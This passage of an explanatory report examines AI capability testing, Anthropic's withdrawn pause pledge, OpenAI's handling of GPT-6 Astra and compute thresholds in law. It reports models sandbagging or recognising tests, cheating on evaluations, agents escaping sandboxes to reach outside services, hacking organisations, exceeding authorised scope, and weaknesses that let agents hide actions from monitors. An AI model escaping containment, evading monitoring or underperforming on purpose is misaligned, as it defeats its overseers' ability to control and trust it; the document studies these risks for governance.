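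Showing that a model lacks an ability takes far more attempts than showing that it has one. At 95 per cent confidence, ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26 per cent, and ruling out rates of 1 per cent or more takes 299 failures in a row. Low rates matter if an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30 per cent, five independent attempts have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the first attempt and block the rest, but AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

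### Why a score is a lower bound

Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. When elicitation is poor, the test understates what the model can do. A simple way to improve elicitation is to let the model work for longer by processing more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that if performance is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on ability.

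Limits on tokens cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

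A fixed correction, like the one for Soviet magnitudes, cannot make up for a low token limit, because the benefit of extra tokens varies with the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far higher token limits than usual. Scores on difficult mathematics problems rose by an average of 12 percentage points when the limit went from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Scores on a set of medical questions hardly changed, even at several hundred times the usual limit. On hacking tasks, all ten models in the study were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the test did not reveal a ceiling for any of them.

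On a test of expert knowledge, repeated attempts added 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was correct. Somebody trying to break into a computer gets this kind of feedback automatically, since the attempt either works or fails.

Newer models usually make better use of a large token budget, so testing with a fixed token limit can understate progress as well as ability. AISI calculated that the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. AISI used the smaller limit to keep results comparable over time, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

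A lower bound on a model's performance in a test does not establish a minimum for the harm it could do outside the test. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can handle, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google. He attributes this partly to testers' preference for tasks with a clear result that a computer can check. METR has begun to test other kinds of task. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A score can therefore understate a model's skill at hacking while overstating its ability to run a research project. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant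 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

One alternative is to look at what happens inside a company. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's records and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to the company's index of test scores, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful from the published report because it might have helped competitors, so outsiders had to trust METR's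 judgment.

### Ability gained after the first test

The two versions of Mythos Preview show how quickly a test result can go out of date. Epoch AI explains that the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the later one was much stronger. People who disagreed about how dangerous the model was had sometimes looked at tests of different versions. AISI concluded that an important jump in ability can happen without a new model.

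Ability can also rise without further training. The adapter raised Astra's score without changing the model itself, and a larger token budget can do the same. As processing gets cheaper, users will be able to afford budgets that only well-funded laboratories can afford today. A developer that tests a model only at today's typical budgets may therefore learn little about what the same model will do for users a year later.

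If a developer promises to test a model at the end of the main training run, the test would miss any abilities added by later training. Testing just before release would cover that training, but not abilities the model gains from tools that appear afterwards. Repeated tests would cover these gaps, but if one found a dangerous ability in a model already in public use, the developer would have to restrict a product its customers relied on.

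### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the yield of an underground explosion, an AI model's behaviour may change if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The model might behave well only while it expects to be watched, or deliberately fail a task that would lead its developer to restrict it. Deliberate failure would make even a well-designed capability test misleading, because giving the model more tokens and better tools would not reveal the hidden ability.

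METR had access to Sol's written reasoning and found that the model thought a lot about its test environment. The misconduct METR found was mostly open, and the cheating risked raising Sol's scores rather than lowering them. This openness somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

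A few months later OpenAI reported such an improvement. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness limits what its tests of Astra's behaviour can show. The drop may well reflect better training, but by METR's argument the number of flags alone cannot establish this. Reading the model's reasoning helps as long as it is candid, which is why METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on how its reasoning looks.

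### Margins and false alarms

Defenders of capability thresholds can answer that they do not need an exact measurement. A developer can set the threshold well below the point of danger and assume a model has crossed it unless tests show otherwise. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, described the argument this rule requires, in which testers give a model harder and harder tasks until it fails, then infer that it cannot do anything more demanding. Painter contrasted this with reports that explore what a model can do without establishing an upper limit.

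The method works when a model is far below the threshold. METR put the 50% horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, between 75 and 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step. If danger began at 40 hours, the upper end of that interval would be only about a seventh of the threshold. The interval for Sol reaches 40 hours even under METR's usual scoring, so a cautious developer would have to respond, although the best estimate is only 11.3 hours.

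The drawback of this caution grows with the width of the interval. Suppose horizons double every four months, about the rate AISI calculates from METR's recent results, and the developer responds as soon as the upper end of the interval reaches the danger line. If the upper end is twice the best estimate, the response comes about four months before the danger arrives. If it is 3.5 times the estimate, as for Sol with cheating counted as failure, the response comes about seven months early. With cheating left out, Sol's upper end is 160 times the estimate, and the response comes about 29 months early.

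Small samples also cause false alarms. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent success on a simulated attack, and each model gets ten attempts. Two successes would set off an alarm, because the upper end of the interval would still be above 50 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would succeed at least twice 62 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, it would need 40 successes to set off the alarm, which would almost never happen. But at up to 100 million tokens each, as in AISI's tests, 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens. They also wouldn't correct for poor elicitation, because the tester would be repeating the same flawed test.

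A false accusation about Soviet tests did the American government little harm. But a false alarm delays a company that tests its own models, so the company has a reason to prefer a narrow interval and a favourable reading of unclear results. It can still be cautious, as OpenAI was when it treated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks.

Painter expected it to become harder to argue, for almost every danger, that a model is safe because it lacks the necessary abilities, since models would soon succeed even at tasks that took skilled people a full day. He suggested that limits might have to depend on other evidence, such as reports of incidents, and that developers should prepare to rely on safeguards instead. If the available tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability in any new model, a cautious developer has to treat every new model as having crossed the threshold. The threshold then becomes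 a permanent requirement for safeguards.

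## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Once tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, a limit depends on whether the safeguards are ready and on what the developer does if they are not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It never announced a pause under that promise and withdrew it in February 2026.

### The if-then commitment

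Anthropic's promise was an if-then commitment, under which a developer whose model reaches a given capability must have the required safeguards in place or halt. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on it. In his example, the developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting weapons advice from the model, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights, the file of parameters that would let them run it themselves. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing development when the first warning signs appeared.

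People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can support the same commitment, because those who expect them soon get safeguards soon, and sceptics expect it to require little more than some tests. The prospect of a halt also gives a company a reason to prepare. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments partly as a trial for regulation, which could later provide outside enforcement.

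### From the first policy to ASL-3

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

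Anthropic's original wording was slightly softer than an outright pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures. The clause did not specify how long a pause would last or name an outsider who could call for one.

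Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective from 14 May 2025, described the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic would again decide which levels were acceptable.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had ruled out that earlier models had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. It could not do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed it. The safeguards include separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen conversations for dangerous content, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model's weights.

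This was a success for the if-then approach. Anthropic treated an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as a cautious developer should, and applied the safeguards it had promised. But the safeguards were ready when it released the model, so the episode did not show whether Anthropic would have stopped without them.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it Anthropic separated what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

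| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams to make new and far deadlier ones | Apply safeguards of at least this strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make a similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers |
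| Having the access and skill to sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and how Anthropic monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research, including AI research | Log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

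Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so it no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short of what it considers necessary. The remaining part of the pledge is in an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and it depends on them.

A pause is still possible in two situations. The first is when Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are following the recommendations, in which case it has undertaken to follow them too. The second is when Anthropic is well ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The AI policy newsletter Transformer described the condition as a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic itself judges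 whether either condition holds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

The second condition makes some sense for weapons, because a second model with the same dangerous knowledge adds less risk than the first. It makes less sense for sabotage, because every company that relies on an untrustworthy model creates another opportunity for sabotage. The condition also means that if three companies with this policy are equally advanced, none of them has to stop.

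### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument was that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued with weak safeguards, it said, the least careful developers would determine how fast development went, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic also cited the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

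As a separate reason, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It therefore now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, instead of a fixed list for each safety level. This is more honest about the state of testing, but it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic conceded that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

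The argument about competitors is sound if a pause would be long, rivals are close behind and the company that pauses would lose most of its influence. The last condition is doubtful. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that responsible practices spread because other companies copy them. He acknowledges that this still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and its promise to pause was valuable to outsiders largely because it was supposed to hold under competition.

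Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had replaced a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses, and that a member of its board wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast". Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made future agreements between companies and governments harder. Karnofsky supported the change. He now considered the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and preferred ambitious goals.

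### Why Anthropic could withdraw the pledge

The board member's phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Anthropic, by contrast, judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, and it could rewrite its policy, which by July 2026 had gone through nine versions in less than three years. No regulator or contract held it to the old text, so it had not given up its freedom of choice in Schelling's sense.

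A pause would also have put Anthropic alone at a competitive disadvantage. Some invented numbers show why a company in that position might withdraw its pledge before anyone can test it. Suppose the company would lose 20 units by halting while its competitors carried on, 15 in trust by breaking the pledge at the threshold, and 6 by withdrawing the pledge in advance. At the threshold, it would break the pledge, because 15 is less than 20. If it sees only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, keeping the pledge has an expected loss of 1.5, so it has no reason to withdraw. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the expected loss is 7.5, and the company would lose less by withdrawing early.

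A company is therefore most likely to drop a pledge like this when it is about to matter. Anthropic's explanation fits this pattern. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". If its competitors had to stop as well, a halt might cost only 5. The company would then keep its word at the threshold, and even with a 50 per cent chance of having to halt, the pledge's expected cost would be 2.5.

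### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic suffered no visible financial harm. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nobody knows what investors would have paid if the pledge had still been in place, but they may well have preferred a company that was free to keep training.

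Anthropic lost goodwill among people who work on AI safety, though the pledge was only one cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. Their main complaint was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, however, included version 3.0 in a list of grievances that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Most of these critics had little influence over the company's revenue, so they could do little to constrain it.

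The damage to trust in other pledges is harder to measure and may matter more. A competitor deciding whether to slow down must now assume that Anthropic could change its policy again, and the same doubt applies to companies that have never made such a promise.

Anthropic also gave up some of the pressure that the threat of a halt had put on its staff. Version 3.0 relies instead on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which the company grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It reported reaching this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is evidence that Anthropic can make progress on safeguards without the threat of a halt, although it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of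 reaching and had not promised to stop anything if it failed.

### Pauses after incidents

Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer of 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It described these measures on 31 August in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

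Anthropic had not said in advance that it would pause in this way after such an incident. But the incidents gave it a stronger reason to act than a test score would have, because outsiders had suffered a break-in and another could follow at any time. These pauses are evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety. Amodei says that it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead, and even Mowshowitz accepts that several of its decisions were expensive. But a response that depends on an incident comes after the damage, and nobody outside the company could have predicted how far the response would go.

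### A threshold met, and a delay

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerating AI research. Version 3.0 had set this threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an update to the definition. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic now asks whether it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The threshold is harder to meet because the increase must be attributed to automation, but easier to meet because expected progress counts.

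In the August report Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought the company might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not. When estimates are this close to the threshold, the outcome depends on the judge's opinion. After METR published its wider study of Anthropic in early November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

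Anthropic reached the same conclusion on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models. It said so in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which probably gave Anthropic a stronger reason to disclose the finding than its own policy did. In an earlier amendment, it had admitted that it had not noticed a significant past acceleration until afterwards.

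Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes the logging, security projects and tests listed in the table, but not a halt. Yet on 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would use the time to protect its weights better and improve alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

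This closely resembles what the 2023 policy would have required of a company whose safeguards had fallen behind, except that Anthropic chose the timing and length, which limited the setback. If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay leaves a model's horizon about a fifth shorter than it would have been on the same date. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, though rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating. Investors evidently did not regard a short delay as a disaster, but they could view an open-ended halt very differently.

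Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a version of this on its own, with a 14-day wait.

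## OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the highest threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. Two days later it began releasing the model. The policy allowed the release of a model that crossed this threshold if it had stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided what those safeguards were and whether they were good enough.

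### The promise to halt

The policy in force was the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

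For cyberattacks, a model counts as Critical if it can do either of these things:

- without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working code to exploit them;
- given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a clear response, but read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified these measures, even if it has not implemented them. A separate passage requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. It does not specify what OpenAI must stop doing if the safeguards fail to do this.

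No Critical standard existed when OpenAI published the framework. An appendix lists security controls for High models, such as strict limits on staff access and independent audits, but none for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework gives nobody outside the company the power to order a halt.

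OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's. They are hard to meet because OpenAI would need to know how the competitor protects its models. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its decisions on Astra in August and on 1 September.

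### Four weeks from suspicion to release

OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems when it tested Astra. According to Fortune (2026), some of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused all work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each project before letting it resume.

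On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing.

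OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model practises tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that a significant number of other projects were too. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

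One of the new rules was more precise than anything in the framework. If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue. But OpenAI allows up to another 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so an agent might have an hour before anyone stops it. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, which makes it a continuing expense of the kind Quek calls an installment cost.

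OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out the evidence for the designation on 1 September. Astra scored perfectly on a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks. This is strong evidence, but one browser and one operating system are hardly the "many" systems in the definition, and a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited that word.

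In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would still have a 36 per cent chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. The chance of a successful attack should be lower, because OpenAI also screens conversations with separate classifiers and applies stricter rules to suspicious accounts. In simulated hacking tasks based on the July incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement if Astra did not recognise that it was being tested.

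OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people working on cyberdefence through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, another OpenAI model, still in training, exploited a configuration error to get out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

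During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack the training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that after the July incident the company had kept a few outside connections for functions such as logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. OpenAI had restarted its largest run in August on the grounds that its security now met a higher standard, so either that standard was too low or OpenAI had overestimated its own security.

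OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and the agents use stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what improvements that would take.

The evidence that it was safe to resume comes mostly from OpenAI. The company said publicly that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told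 them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

While training was suspended, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Holding it back was a sacrifice, since OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and had planned to sell it within weeks. But OpenAI lost less than a company with nothing else to offer would have, because it could still sell the original Astra.

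### Which steps the framework required

OpenAI's actions between July and October 2026 compare with the text of the framework as follows:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Relation to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused work with tools and code after the Hugging Face incident | Improvised: the framework requires a review when safeguards fail, but no pause |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical | Went further: OpenAI had promised to publish results only for major releases |
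| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet new controls | Required in some form, but the text suggests a wider halt |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Partly improvised: the pause was not limited to Critical models, and the framework sets no length |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | Allowed if the safeguards were sufficient |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Required by the evidence |
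| 3 September | Released Astra with limits on its hacking functions | Allowed: restricted access is one of the safeguards the framework suggests |
| 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models | Improvised |
| Late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Required if its safeguards were insufficient |
| 28 September | Proposed safety documentation before training continues | Went further: the framework's reports on safeguards concern deployment |

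The partial pause of 7 August is the hardest to classify. If being unable to rule out the threshold counts as reaching it, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. It announced a list of stricter controls that day and stopped only the work that didn't meet them. If that list was the Critical standard, the required halt ended the same day. But OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had defined its stronger security requirements over a period of weeks and had started to implement them, which suggests that the standard was still unfinished on 7 August.

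OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only once it has confirmed that a model is Critical. The halt would then never have applied to Astra, because OpenAI confirmed the designation in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient. Any developer could avoid a halt this way by delaying the designation. Schelling had warned about vague limits for this reason. OpenAI admitted that Astra had crossed the threshold, but the framework was vague enough about the consequences to allow this without a full halt.

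### Safety cases and the unfinished rewrite

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical, so the rewrite was already late when the company designated Astra Critical two weeks later. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December. It described its new practices in a series of posts instead, which makes it harder to tell which practices are commitments.

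The most ambitious of these practices is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which accidents can be deadly have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to decide whether to develop a model as well as whether to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

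Under a capability threshold, training can continue until tests suggest that the model has become dangerous. If OpenAI applied its proposal strictly, training would stop until someone made a good argument that it was safe. This stricter rule suits a period when tests can rarely rule out a dangerous ability.

A safety case for training might have to show that agents cannot reach the internet. OpenAI now relies on a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these three barriers fails in one escape attempt out of 20. If the failures are independent, an agent gets past all three in one attempt out of 8,000. But if a shared logging service lets an agent bypass all three in one attempt out of 100, the total risk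 is about one in 100, and adding a fourth barrier that the same service bypasses would hardly reduce it. The safety case would therefore have to address shared weaknesses like those OpenAI's agents found in September.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. By November it said it had introduced them, and that a model needed a safety review after training before employees could use it, and again before public release. It wrote that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" be involved in these decisions. OpenAI judges its own safety cases, whereas an outside regulator must accept the evidence that an airliner is safe before it can enter service.

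### Whether the threshold worked

Those who think the threshold worked can point to a change in OpenAI's conduct within a day. Until 7 August, OpenAI required its new monitoring only for reinforcement learning and for tests that involved tools. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended the requirement to all use of the model with tools. It also stopped non-compliant work on Astra, told the public about its suspicion before it had finished testing, and later withheld the most dangerous functions from ordinary customers. OpenAI says the stronger security standards were expensive and delayed its research. All of this was more likely because OpenAI had published the framework in December 2023, long before its models came close to such abilities.

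The argument that the threshold failed begins with the release two days after the designation. Someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably not have expected OpenAI to be selling a Critical model and training future versions of it within a month of the first warning. Most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also had causes other than the threshold. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) said the company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in August mainly as a response to the Hugging Face incident, and the September pause followed an escape.

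The speed of the release is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because OpenAI never promised in the framework to keep a Critical model off the market. It had also been strengthening its safeguards for almost four weeks when it confirmed the designation. OpenAI wrote the Critical standard only when it needed one and then judged its own compliance, which is more damaging. The escape on 20 September happened in training rather than in the released product, but it showed that OpenAI could be wrong about its safeguards within weeks of declaring them adequate.

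The pauses were also short, lasting two weeks in August and 11 days in September. If time horizons double every four months and each pause delayed OpenAI's progress by its full length, its models' horizons would be about 13 per cent shorter than if it had not paused. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept a delay of that size, but at that rate a company that stopped for a year while its competitors continued would fall three doublings behind.

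OpenAI's leaders have since complained about this risk. On 1 December its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require every developer to prove its safeguards were sufficient whenever a model was about to cross a set threshold. OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might play.

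## Compute thresholds in European and American law

Unlike a company pledge, a law can bind competitors too and be enforced by someone other than the developer. The European Union and several American states have laws that identify frontier developers by the amount of computation they use. The European law and its main American counterparts set no limit on the size of a training run. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties and faces penalties only if it neglects them.

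### The European line at 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. A model belongs to this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such abilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers added a compute threshold as a simpler test. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law currently presumes that a model has these abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

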